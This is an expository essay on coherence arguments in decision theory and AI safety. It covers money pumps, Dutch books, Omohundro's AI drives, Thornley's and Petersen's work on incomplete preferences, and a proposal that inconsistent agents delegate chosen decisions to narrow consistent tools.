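# Delegating decisions to narrow consistent tools as protection against exploitation

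## Exploitation, coherence and the idea of delegating

Delegating to narrow consistent tools is a way for an agent with inconsistent preferences to stop losing money because of them. The agent, which may be a person, a company or an AI system, hands one class of decisions to a procedure that applies a single fixed standard, and leaves its other preferences unchanged. The idea comes from a debate about coherence in decision theory and AI safety. An agent is coherent when its preferences and beliefs fit the pattern of maximizing the expected value of one utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Some writers on AI expect advanced agents to become coherent throughout because incoherence exposes them to exploitation, in which an agent loses something to another party through its own inconsistency. Delegation is relevant to that expectation if it protects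 an agent equally well and takes less effort than becoming coherent throughout.

### Preferences and expected utility

In this debate, an agent prefers A to B if it would take A when it could have either. Most options have uncertain outcomes, so decision theorists apply preferences to prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving the umbrella at home might mean a 0.8 chance of getting wet and a 0.2 chance of staying dry.

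That example comes from the philosopher Adam Bales. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces expected value with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility theory keeps the sum and changes what goes into it. Utilities take the place of pounds, since money is seldom all that an agent cares about, and the agent's own degrees of belief, or credences, take the place of objective chances, which the agent usually does not know. For an act *a*,

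EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over every state *s* that the world might be in, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in that state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* there. A maximizer picks the act with the highest total. It need not do the arithmetic. For predicting behaviour, it is enough that the agent chooses as if it did.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function of this kind can represent the preferences of any agent that meets four conditions, known as axioms:

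- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third prospect C dilutes both.

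An agent is globally coherent if its choices fit one utility function across all its decisions, and locally coherent if they do so only within some class of decisions. People come closest to local coherence at work. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) looked for people who resemble expected-utility maximizers and could offer only financial traders, who try to maximize expected money "only in their professional work".

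### The circle of cities

An agent that breaks the transitivity axiom can waste resources. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving their situation by their own values.

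Suppose the traveller starts in Memphis with $600 and a carrier charges $20 a move. In Memphis the traveller prefers Chicago, in Chicago it prefers New York, and in New York it prefers Memphis. It pays for all three moves and is back in Memphis with $540. After ten laps it has no money left. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it where it began with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, gives a similar example in which a dean rotates a new professor through three job contracts, charging $20 a swap. By the time the professor has the original contract back, the dean has made $60.

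Gustafsson thinks the traveller cannot hold these preferences and refuse to pay to satisfy them. An agent who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so must be willing to give up some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. The money pump therefore still works if the fee is small enough.

The traveller's three moves together are a dominated choice, a choice or combination of choices that is worse than another available one by the agent's own standard. The traveller would agree that staying in Memphis with $600 is better than returning there with $540, but it misses this because it evaluates each move separately, which is called narrow bracketing.

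Looking ahead helps up to a point. Suppose the traveller knows the carrier will make exactly three offers. It can see that from New York it would go on to Memphis, so moving to New York means paying to end up in Memphis. It prefers to stay in Chicago, so it takes the first trip and refuses the second. This leaves it $20 poorer but better off by its own preferences.

But Gustafsson has a pump that also works on agents with foresight, and it can be applied to the cities example. The carrier first offers to let the traveller settle in Memphis for good, for $20. If the traveller refuses, the carrier offers a free and final move to New York. If it refuses again, the last offer is a free move to Chicago. A traveller that refused all three would stay in Memphis and pay nothing. But a traveller with foresight reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would choose Chicago over Memphis. At the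 second offer, it would therefore be choosing between New York and Chicago, and would take New York. At the first, it is choosing between New York and Memphis less $20, so it pays if it would still prefer Memphis after paying $20. It then pays to stay where it could have stayed for free, even though it knew about all the offers in advance. Unlike the simple pump, this one doesn't depend on narrow bracketing, because cyclic preferences are enough.

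A round trip is not always a loss. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who flew to Paris and home again, when the customer simply wanted a holiday. Grace is answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued more broadly that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, if only one that gives the top score to exactly that behaviour. Grace accepts this but replies that coherence depends on the motives behind the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan with morning classes, and then saves $1 by restricting the membership to evenings. The assistant has done well if it wanted to say yes to salesmen. But if it wanted good access and low cost, and weighed them differently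 at each step, it has left the user paying a dollar more than under the first contract for hours that exclude the extra classes. Whether an agent has lost anything therefore depends on what it wants, and a tool meant to protect the agent needs some account of that.

### Gaps in a ranking, and bets

Unlike the traveller, who has too many preferences to fit in one order, an agent with incomplete preferences has too few to rank all its options. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention a person deciding whether to migrate who does not know how to weigh political freedom against material security. This differs from indifference, because a gift of $100 for choosing one country would settle the matter for someone indifferent between the two, but someone who cannot compare them may remain just as stuck.

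An agent with gaps in its preferences can also lose money. The migrant might swap a permit for the first country for a permit for the second, and later pay a fee to swap back, having no preference against either trade. But the migrant's preferences don't require either trade, whereas the traveller's require every trade in the cycle. An agent with gaps can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Partly for this reason, Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that money pumps prove the axioms. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such easy protection, at least while it chooses by its preferences among the options still open to it.

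Continuity is a further exception. Bales points out that nobody has found a true money pump against an agent that violates it. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and will still pay a penny however small the risk becomes. This may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so a loss isn't guaranteed.

An agent's beliefs can also expose it to a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, takes an agent that believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. A ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true is worth 51 cents to this agent, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both for $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets like this,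 each acceptable to the agent but together certain to lose, is called a Dutch book. If the agent's degrees of belief summed to less than one, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead. The Encyclopedia's main entry on Dutch books stresses that each bet is fair by the agent's own odds, with an expected value of zero. The loss comes only from the combination, as with the traveller's three moves.

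### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) uses examples like these to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives". These are tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to turn goals into a utility function and approximate rational economic behaviour.

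In his lecture, Omohundro argues that a system powerful enough to change its own software or hardware has a strong reason to do so, because a single improvement benefits it for its whole future. A careless change could make it work against its present goals from then on, so it will first study itself and make those goals explicit. It will then find its inconsistencies. By the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro reads it, any agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximizer is open to exploitation. He uses "exploitation" for any loss of resources with no compensating benefit by the system's own values, so his traveller counts as exploited even if no one else is involved.

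Other parties also push an agent towards coherence. An adversary that discovers an irrationality can use it to take money from the agent, and competing species exploit each other's weaknesses in a similar way during evolution. The exploited party either overcomes the weakness or loses out. But rivals create pressure to fix only the irrationalities they are currently exploiting. A system that examines its own structure can consider all its vulnerabilities, including those no rival has noticed yet. Omohundro says it will have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The end result is a globally coherent agent.

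Much depends on that condition about expense, though Omohundro (2013) expected it to matter less and less. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, he describes irrationalities as opportunities for self-improvement and says that systems become more rational as they acquire resources. He also observes that an efficiency gain requires a one-time investment but benefits a system for the rest of its life, and one could say the same of repairing a preference. Still, the benefit of a repair depends on how much the system was losing to the flaw. Armstrong and colleagues note that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks without being repeatedly drained by the same trick. An AI system that was equally hard to exploit would be under only weak pressure to become fully rational. A committed maximizer would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, they add, but a system that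 is not yet a maximizer has no reason to share that attitude.

### Three routes to coherence

Grace lists three ways this argument could matter in practice. An agent may have an incentive to reform its own incoherent preferences. The processes that produce agents, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour coherent ones. And coherent agents may have an advantage over incoherent ones in competition. Coherence pressure is any such incentive or selection effect that makes agents more coherent over time.

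AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which may be hard if it lies in a logical relation among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must move the agent towards coherence; the agent could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because each exchange was good. Finally, the agent must be able to change its preferences. The traveller might fail to meet any of these conditions, and would then keep circling however sound the argument against it.

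The other two routes do not require the agent to notice anything. A developer who finds an assistant wasting money at the gym can retrain it, and a rival firm with a better assistant can take its customers. Grace discusses these routes only briefly and expects them to work much like self-reform. She acknowledges that nobody knows how strong any of the pressures are. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, but she warns against reading too much into that, since computers have already done quickly things that took human evolution far longer.

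Grace guesses that reform would usually change an agent only mildly. A creature that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve and otherwise stay much the same, but waste less. Cyclic preferences don't allow such a compromise, because one of them has to be given up. Bales considers an AI system with cyclic preferences that is designing its successor. Suppose the system prefers C to A, but removes the cycle by making its successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A in place of C, which the designer considers a change for the worse. In the travel example, a traveller reformed to prefer Memphis to Chicago would spend money to get away from Chicago, the city the traveller preferred before the reform.

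Armstrong and colleagues see a larger danger here. A maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that does not understand itself well could write the function badly and permanently lose things it cares about. It might reasonably decide that becoming rational throughout is too risky, even though it wants the protection from exploitation that this would bring.

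### The alternative

An agent in that position could limit its consistency to the cases where consistency is useful. Bales argues that, for an AI system, the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits. He then suggests, similarly, that such systems may behave like expected-utility maximizers only in the cases where they are most likely to be exploited. That would also make the computation more manageable, since maximizing over a narrow range of cases is easier than maximizing over everything.

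Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has made a similar point about human values. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, in which an agent's values are many separate influences on its decisions, or "shards", each active only in some contexts. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, by the pseudonymous DragonGod (2023), quotes Turner calling utility "a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds can use it to plan without wasting resources that could have brought more of either. He says it does not follow that this person has a single utility function for all contexts.

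Turner's person picks up the stick and puts it down again, but the stick could also be something separate from the person. In the discussion under DragonGod's post, one commenter argued that agents will tend to resolve the inconsistencies they care about but will not want to become global maximizers, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present preferences oppose. Another replied that such agents could still build separate maximizers without changing themselves. The second commenter meant this as an objection, because it is little comfort that agents stay incoherent if they go on to build coherent ones. This is a serious worry if they build a general-purpose maximizer. If the maximizer decides only one class of choices, however, building it is a way for the agent to protect itself.

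Narrow tools of this kind already exist. Tan and colleagues describe AI tools as agents that are at best locally coherent, and support this by analysing how goals vary by context. Their examples include theorem provers, classical planners (programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal) and robot vacuum cleaners. Such a system does a bounded amount of computation on some input and stops when it finds an answer or runs out of time. People are usually willing to trade off their values within a single task, even if they would refuse to do so for their lives as a whole, so a utility function can represent what they want from that task. Tan and colleagues discuss what kind of AI to build, and do not propose tools as protection for an owner with incoherent preferences. But such an owner would need a system that ranks its options consistently within one task and has no influence outside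 it.

The arrangement has four parts. The delegating agent is the inconsistent agent that hands over some of its decisions. The tool is the procedure that decides one class of choices by a fixed, consistent standard. The objective is the utility function or ordering the tool uses, and the scope rule determines which decisions go to the tool. For instance, the traveller might give all its bookings to a program that ranks Memphis first, New York second and Chicago third, and that counts every fee as a cost. The scope rule is "anything that involves a ticket", so the carrier now has to deal with the program instead of the traveller. The traveller may still prefer Chicago whenever it is in Memphis, and its preferences about food or friends may be cyclic.

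Omohundro argues that an agent with exploitable preferences has reason to reform itself thoroughly. The traveller, by contrast, has kept all its preferences and given up only the right to act on some of them. The case for delegating depends on whether narrow, consistent tools can protect an incoherent agent from exploitation without that reform.

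## How a consistent tool closes a money pump

The booking program stops the carrier's money pump because it values cities and money on a single scale, and a series of trades that each move up the scale cannot end lower than it began.

### The set-up

A complete holding is a pair *x* = (*g*, *m*), where *m* is the agent's money and *g* is everything else it has. An offer (*x*, *y*) lets an agent that holds *x* exchange it for *y*. The agent may have a preference about any such offer, and these preferences need not be consistent with one another. The scope rule sends offers in a class *D* to the tool and leaves the rest to the agent. For the traveller, *D* contains every offer that involves a ticket.

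The tool has one fixed function *v*, which gives every complete holding a number. It rises with money, so of two holdings with the same *g*, the one with more money gets the higher number. The tool accepts an offer exactly when

*v*(*y*) > *v*(*x*)

Suppose the agent's holdings change only through offers that the tool accepts. Then no series of trades can return the agent to the goods it started with and less money. To see why, call the successive holdings *x*₀, *x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ. Each accepted trade raised *v*, so

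*v*(*x*₀) < *v*(*x*₁) < ... < *v*(*x*ₙ)

If the last holding had the original goods and less money, *v*(*x*ₙ) would be lower than *v*(*x*₀), because *v* rises with money. That contradicts the chain of inequalities. The chain also rules out a return to exactly the starting holding, so this tool won't trade in a cycle even when the trades are free. A tool that also accepted ties could complete a free cycle, but it could not lose money by doing so.

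The proof assumes nothing about the agent's own preferences, which may be as cyclic as the traveller's, and very little about *v*. A program that ranked Chicago first would be equally safe from the carrier, though the traveller might like the results less.

### The carrier meets the program

Suppose the program assigns $60 to being in Memphis, $30 to New York and nothing to Chicago, then adds the traveller's money to get *v*. This time the traveller starts in Chicago with $600, so *v* is 600. The carrier keeps offering the next city in the cycle for $20.

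| Offer | Traveller alone | *v* after the move, against *v* before | Traveller with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago to New York | Accepts, $580 left | 610 against 600 | Accepts, $580 left |
| New York to Memphis | Accepts, $560 left | 620 against 610 | Accepts, $560 left |
| Memphis to Chicago | Accepts, $540 left | 540 against 620 | Refuses, $560 left |

From here, a traveller without the program starts another lap, while the program refuses the trip to Chicago every time the carrier offers it. The $40 the program spent took the traveller from the lowest-ranked city to the highest, so by its own standard the money was not wasted. The program's values for the cities also limit the carrier's fees, which over any series of trades must total less than the gain in the city's value. That gain is at most $60, and it is zero for a round trip.

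Charging for only some of the swaps doesn't help the carrier. Gustafsson describes a pump in which the first two swaps are free and only the last has a small fee. That fee is enough to exploit cyclic preferences, but a tool with a fixed *v* refuses any swap to an option it scores lower, even if the swap is free.

The program also resists the pump that catches a traveller with foresight, in which the carrier offers to settle the traveller in Memphis for $20 before offering free moves to New York and Chicago. The program works back from the last offer and finds that it would refuse both moves. It would stay in Memphis anyway, so paying to settle there gains nothing. It turns down all three offers, and the traveller keeps the $20.

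Avoiding losses is easier than capturing every gain. Suppose the carrier offers a traveller in Chicago a free and final move to New York, and would offer a free move to Memphis if the traveller refused. A program that prefers Memphis to New York, but accepts each improvement as it comes, goes to New York and misses Memphis. It has made a dominated choice by its own standard, although it has not been money-pumped. To avoid this, the program must compare whole plans. Under certainty, comparing plans still protects it from loss, because it can always choose the plan of refusing every offer.

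### The preference that the tool overrules

In Memphis the traveller wants to go to Chicago, even for $20, and the program refuses. Any tool of this kind must refuse something the traveller wants. To agree with all three preferences, the program would need

*v*(Memphis) > *v*(New York) > *v*(Chicago) > *v*(Memphis)

and no number is greater than itself. The program has kept two of the preferences and overruled the third. It could have overruled a different one, depending on the choice of *v*, but a fixed *v* cannot keep them all.

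Wherever the traveller is in the cycle, it would rather be in another city. Anything that stops the journey, including running out of money, will therefore strand it somewhere it wants to leave, so the problem doesn't come from a flaw in the program. With the program, the traveller gives up one preference and keeps most of its money.

In a reply to Thornley, Rohin Shah showed that the connection also holds in the other direction. He considered an agent with a definite price for every switch between possible worlds, and assumed that the prices around any loop of switches never add up to more than zero. If this agent would pay to go from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. So an agent of this type that cannot be pumped has no cycle like the traveller's. The program meets Shah's condition because the most it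 will pay for a move is the difference in value between the two cities, and these differences add up to zero around any loop.

### Gambles

A ranking of cities is not enough to decide whether to buy an uncertain ticket. Suppose the carrier sells a $10 standby ticket from Chicago that has an even chance of getting the traveller to Memphis and otherwise leaves it in Chicago. The program can use *v* as the utility and its own probabilities as the credences, and take a trade when doing so raises the expected value of *v*. For a traveller with $600, buying the ticket has an expected value of 0.5 × (60 + 590) + 0.5 × (0 + 590) = 620, compared with 600 for staying put, so the program buys it.

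Half the time the traveller will then still be in Chicago, $10 poorer. The guarantee is therefore weaker for gambles. The agent can still lose through bad luck, but no series of trades the tool accepts can make the agent certain to end up with its original goods and less money. Each accepted trade raises the expected value of *v*. If the tool updates its probabilities consistently, these gains add up, and the expected final value, calculated at the start, is higher than the starting value, whereas a sure loss would make it lower.

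The same reasoning applies to the Dutch book made of two 51-cent tickets, one on a statement and one on its denial, which together return $1. A consistent tool's probabilities for the two must add up to one. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the tool buys the first ticket for an expected gain of 9 cents and refuses the second, which has an expected loss of 11 cents. Whatever the probabilities, it never buys both, because the two expected gains always add up to minus 2 cents.

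The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The function *v* stays fixed. If the traveller resets the program daily, so that Memphis is worth $30 more than Chicago one day and $30 less the next, the program will pay $20 to leave and $20 to come back. Each trip is an improvement by that day's ranking.
- The tool counts all holdings. Suppose the program cannot see a $30 booking fee on trips to Memphis. The carrier pays the traveller $70 to go to Chicago and charges $50, plus the hidden fee, for the return. The program records a gain of 10 each way while the traveller loses $10 a lap. Unsettled bets are holdings too, and the tool has to value a new bet together with them.
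- The tool updates its beliefs by conditionalization. When evidence arrives, the new probability of a statement must equal the old probability of that statement given the evidence.
- No trade bypasses the tool. A traveller who buys tickets to Chicago at the counter will have a program that keeps paying for the trip back.

The condition on beliefs is the least obvious. Suppose the program puts the chance of a storm forecast at 0.5, and the chance of a flight delay given that forecast at 0.6. But when a storm is forecast, the program lowers the chance of a delay to 0.4. A bookmaker sells it a ticket for 59 cents that pays $1 if the flight is delayed, with a refund if no storm is forecast. He also sells it a side bet that wins 8 cents if a storm is forecast and loses 7 cents otherwise. Under the program's initial probabilities, each has an expected gain of half a cent. If a storm is forecast,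 the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 41 cents, a cent more than its expected value under the program's new probability. The program then loses 18 cents on the ticket and wins 8 on the side bet, for a net loss of 10 cents. If no storm is forecast, it loses 7 cents. It therefore loses money in both cases, although each trade had a positive expected value under the probabilities it used at the time.

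### Simpler tools

A tool that calculates expected values has to be consistent in many ways. The proof for trades without risk assumed much less consistency, because it used only the order of the values, not their size. Some tools need even less consistency than that.

| Tool | Consistency it needs | What it costs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing all trades | None | Every gain from trade |
| A memory rule | Strict preferences without cycles, and a record of refused options | Some later choices depend on earlier ones |
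| A fixed ordering | A complete and transitive ranking of holdings | One preference or more in each cycle; no general way to decide gambles |
| An expected-utility maximizer | A ranking with numbers, and consistent probabilities | One preference or more in each cycle |

A traveller who refuses all trades is perfectly safe from the carrier, and would turn down a free ticket to anywhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, made a similar point to Thornley with a rock. Nobody can get a rock to make a dominated choice, but only because it has no preferences. He wanted an example of something powerful that escapes exploitation without being coherent. (Thornley replied that a rock is a poor example of incomplete preferences, since one can describe it as indifferent between all options, and indifference is compatible with completeness.)

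Many writers on AI have assumed that only the last row of the table is safe. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to make dominated choices. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences fit a utility function, not about losses, and the same is true of the later theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

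The complete class theorem shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Shah thought this was an odd standard for a coherence theorem, because every theorem has assumptions and a summary in English will leave some of them out. He agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from the absence of dominated choices alone. Thornley agreed that Shah's result about loops was a theorem, but pointed out that it excludes only cycles. Excluding cycles is what a tool needs to stop a carrier, though an expected-utility maximizer needs more than that.

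### The memory rule

A memory rule does without the completeness axiom. The main money pump against incomplete preferences comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson uses it in his defence of the axiom. The migrant's two permits illustrate it. Suppose the migrant starts with the first permit and $1,000, swaps that permit for the second, and then pays $100 to swap back. The migrant ends up with the first permit and $900.

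Thornley's policy, never to choose an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down, blocks the second swap. The migrant turned down the first permit with $1,000 in the first swap, so the policy rules out taking that permit with $900, and the migrant keeps the second permit. This doesn't go against the migrant's preferences, because the migrant never preferred the first permit with $900 to the second.

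The policy stops money pumps because an agent could only return to its original goods with less money by accepting something strictly worse than what it gave up at the start, which the policy forbids. Thornley also claims that following the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

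Suppose such an agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. If B and C were both worse than A, it would foresee this and take A, so if it goes on, at least one of them is not worse than A. Now suppose B is worse than A, so the policy tells the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would have taken A at the start.

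The argument fails at its last step when preferences are cyclic. Suppose the traveller starts in Memphis with $600 and follows the policy. The traveller pays $20 to go to Chicago, turning down Memphis. The carrier then offers New York for another $20. The traveller prefers New York to Chicago, but New York is worse than Memphis, so the policy rules it out. This stops the pump after one fare, but only by overriding a preference. If the carrier repeats the offer, the policy rules out both options, because New York is still worse than Memphis and Chicago is worse than New York, which the traveller has now turned down. A traveller in this position needs something more, such as a fixed ordering that determines which preference to override.

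Agents whose rankings contain cycles may have other ways to avoid exploitation. *Bracketing Cluelessness* defends two theories of choice under severe uncertainty that can rank prospects in a cycle. Critics say that anyone following these theories could be led to give up value for nothing. The reply is that a natural extension of the theories from single choices to sequences of choices avoids this.

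### Objections to Thornley's policy

Yudkowsky thought he could money-pump an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Whenever the agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and he didn't expect the agent to object. An indifferent agent might not object, but an agent that cannot compare the two goods is free to refuse, and one that follows Thornley's policy will refuse exactly when the swap would complete a loss.

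One commenter in the same discussion described an agent of this kind that is more active than a rock. It prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. It will work hard for more fruit but has no exchange rate between apples and bananas. With the memory rule added, it is hard to see how a trader would exploit it.

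Another commenter found a pump that does not need a full cycle. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays $1 for B and another $1 for A, then accepts $1 to go back to C, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley accepted that this pump works against these preferences. If the memory rule compares complete holdings, it forbids the last trade, because C with a dollar less is worse than the C the agent started with. But the agent then has to keep A when it would rather have C and the dollar, so the rule protects it by overriding a preference, as it did with the traveller.

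The assumption that the agent has foresight is questionable. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C. Offered A or C, it may pick C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley answered that an agent with foresight would expect these trades and take A at once. His critic then added a penny's charge for taking A at the start. The agent would still take A, although it might have chosen C if the later trades had not existed, so it seems to be paying to avoid more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it isn't a dominated choice, since the agent never ends up with something worse than another available option. He also said that he had become less sure that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance. Without that knowledge, the original pump seems to work, which may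 give such systems a reason to have transitive preferences.

### What Petersen proves

Thornley's argument covers a simple decision and can be extended to longer ones. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general version and distinguishes two kinds of money pump. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require it to take each step towards a sure loss, as the traveller's do. In a non-forcing pump, they only permit the steps, as the migrant's do. An agent is unexploitable if it is immune to forcing pumps, and opportunistic if it is also immune to non-forcing ones. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This also deals with another objection made to Thornley, that an agent can make dominated choices by forgoing free money as well as by losing what it has.

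Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first discards every option that is strictly worse than another, then any option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. If A is better than B, and the agent is indifferent between B and C, it discards both B and C, even if it cannot compare A and C directly.

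Bradley proves that this rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences meet a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which excludes any cycle where each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The condition is weaker than transitivity and allows gaps in the preferences. The traveller's preferences violate the condition, and the rule would discard all three cities.

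For sequences of choices, Petersen adds a form of memory. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent keeps the plans still open to it that are acceptable by Bradley's rule. Among these, it avoids any plan that was strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. This memory only breaks ties between acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

These results apply to agents whose preferences meet Suzumura's condition. When outcomes are certain, Bradley's rule alone protects an agent from forcing pumps, even if the agent does not look ahead at all. To be opportunistic, the agent needs Petersen's rule and some planning. If it picks a plan, takes a step and then reconsiders, it will still reach only outcomes that were acceptable at the start. Under uncertainty, this holds as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans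 to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice does not need this assumption, but Bradley's rule alone is not enough for such an agent, which may then miss a gain.

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about choosing between a diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

### Does the memory rule fill the gaps?

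An agent that protects its incomplete preferences this way might end up with complete ones after enough choices. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) describe an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because if "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would equal both of the others, and pepperoni could not be better than mushroom. They call this pattern strong incompleteness.

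Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and accepts only strict improvements. It will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and so miss a later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell imagine such an agent settling its future trades in advance through a kind of contract. They argue that if the resulting choices are not dominated, the agent can no longer have strongly incomplete preferences, because otherwise it could improve the contract.

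Petersen calls this worry trammelling. He argues that it does not arise when the agent has considered its possible future choices from the start, since the rule lets it pick any plan that was acceptable then. It can arise when new options come as a surprise. A migrant who gave up the first permit with $1,000, and is unexpectedly offered it again with $900, has to keep the second permit, although the two are incomparable. But Petersen proves that this effect is limited in cases without chance events. If the migrant can compare permits for the same country by the money that comes with them, but cannot compare permits for different countries, the choice among the best permits for each country stays open however many offers arrive. With five countries, at least five options remain that the rule never ranks against each other.

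In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objected that the agent picks one of several permitted plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, this fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at once. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from A, B and a slightly improved A might pick the improved A next time. Treating it as indifferent between B and the improved A would also lead to mistakes, because an indifferent agent would always take a slightly improved B over both, and this agent might not.

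Much of their disagreement comes from a different problem. Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build AI systems that will not spend resources to cause or prevent their own shutdown, so Wentworth cares whether the gaps show up in a system's behavior. That question matters less to an agent that only wants to stop losing money. One of Petersen's other critics said outright that he was not claiming the agent could do better by its own standard. But an agent that chose the memory rule to preserve its preferences would have reason to care, since the rule can determine some of its later choices.

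The memory rule also faces practical objections. A commenter told Thornley that his agent drops one assumption about preferences only by adding others about foresight and policy, and Thornley agreed. Another critic has argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one could build an equally powerful agent with complete preferences, which would often be simpler. A tool with a fixed ordering needs no record of past offers, and it stops money pumps without knowing the next offer. But to use one, the migrant would have to rank the two permits.

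## Where the tool's objective comes from

Any fixed ranking stops the carrier from exploiting the agent, so the agent needs another basis for choosing which ranking to give its tool. It presumably wants one that matches its own preferences as closely as consistency allows. But those preferences contradict one another, so building the objective means deciding which to change and by how much.

### Two repairs of one cycle

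Suppose an agent would pay $3 to swap *a* for *b*, $2 to swap *b* for *c*, and $1 to swap *c* for *a*. It would then pay $6 to end up back where it started. No utility function fits these payments, because differences in utility around a loop must add up to zero and these add up to 6. A repair has to change one or more of the payments so that the total is zero.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, do this by least squares. They wanted to rank things like films from many people's ratings, but their method needs only one number for each pair of options, so it also works for a single agent. Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be the most the agent would pay to swap *i* for *j*. The method assumes that the agent would want the same sum as compensation for the reverse swap. It then finds the utilities *u* that minimize

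Σ (*u*(*j*) − *u*(*i*) − *Y*ᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the pairs that the agent has compared. The method later became known as HodgeRank, and *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) describes a variant that ranked 17,770 films from about 100 million Netflix ratings.

For the agent above, least squares subtracts 2 from each step. That leaves 1, 0 and −1, so *u*(*a*) = 0, *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*c*) = 1. When the agent has compared every pair, an option's utility can also be computed more quickly as the average of what the agent would pay to reach it from each option, counting zero for the option itself. For *b* this is (3 − 2 + 0)/3 = 1/3, for *c* it is (2 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and for *a* it is (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3. Adding 2/3 to all three gives the least-squares utilities above.

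Another approach is to drop whole preferences until no cycle remains, keeping the total dollar value of the dropped preferences as small as possible. Here that means dropping the $1 preference for *a* over *c*, which leaves *c* over *b* over *a*. If the tool keeps the other two payments, the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0, 3 and 5.

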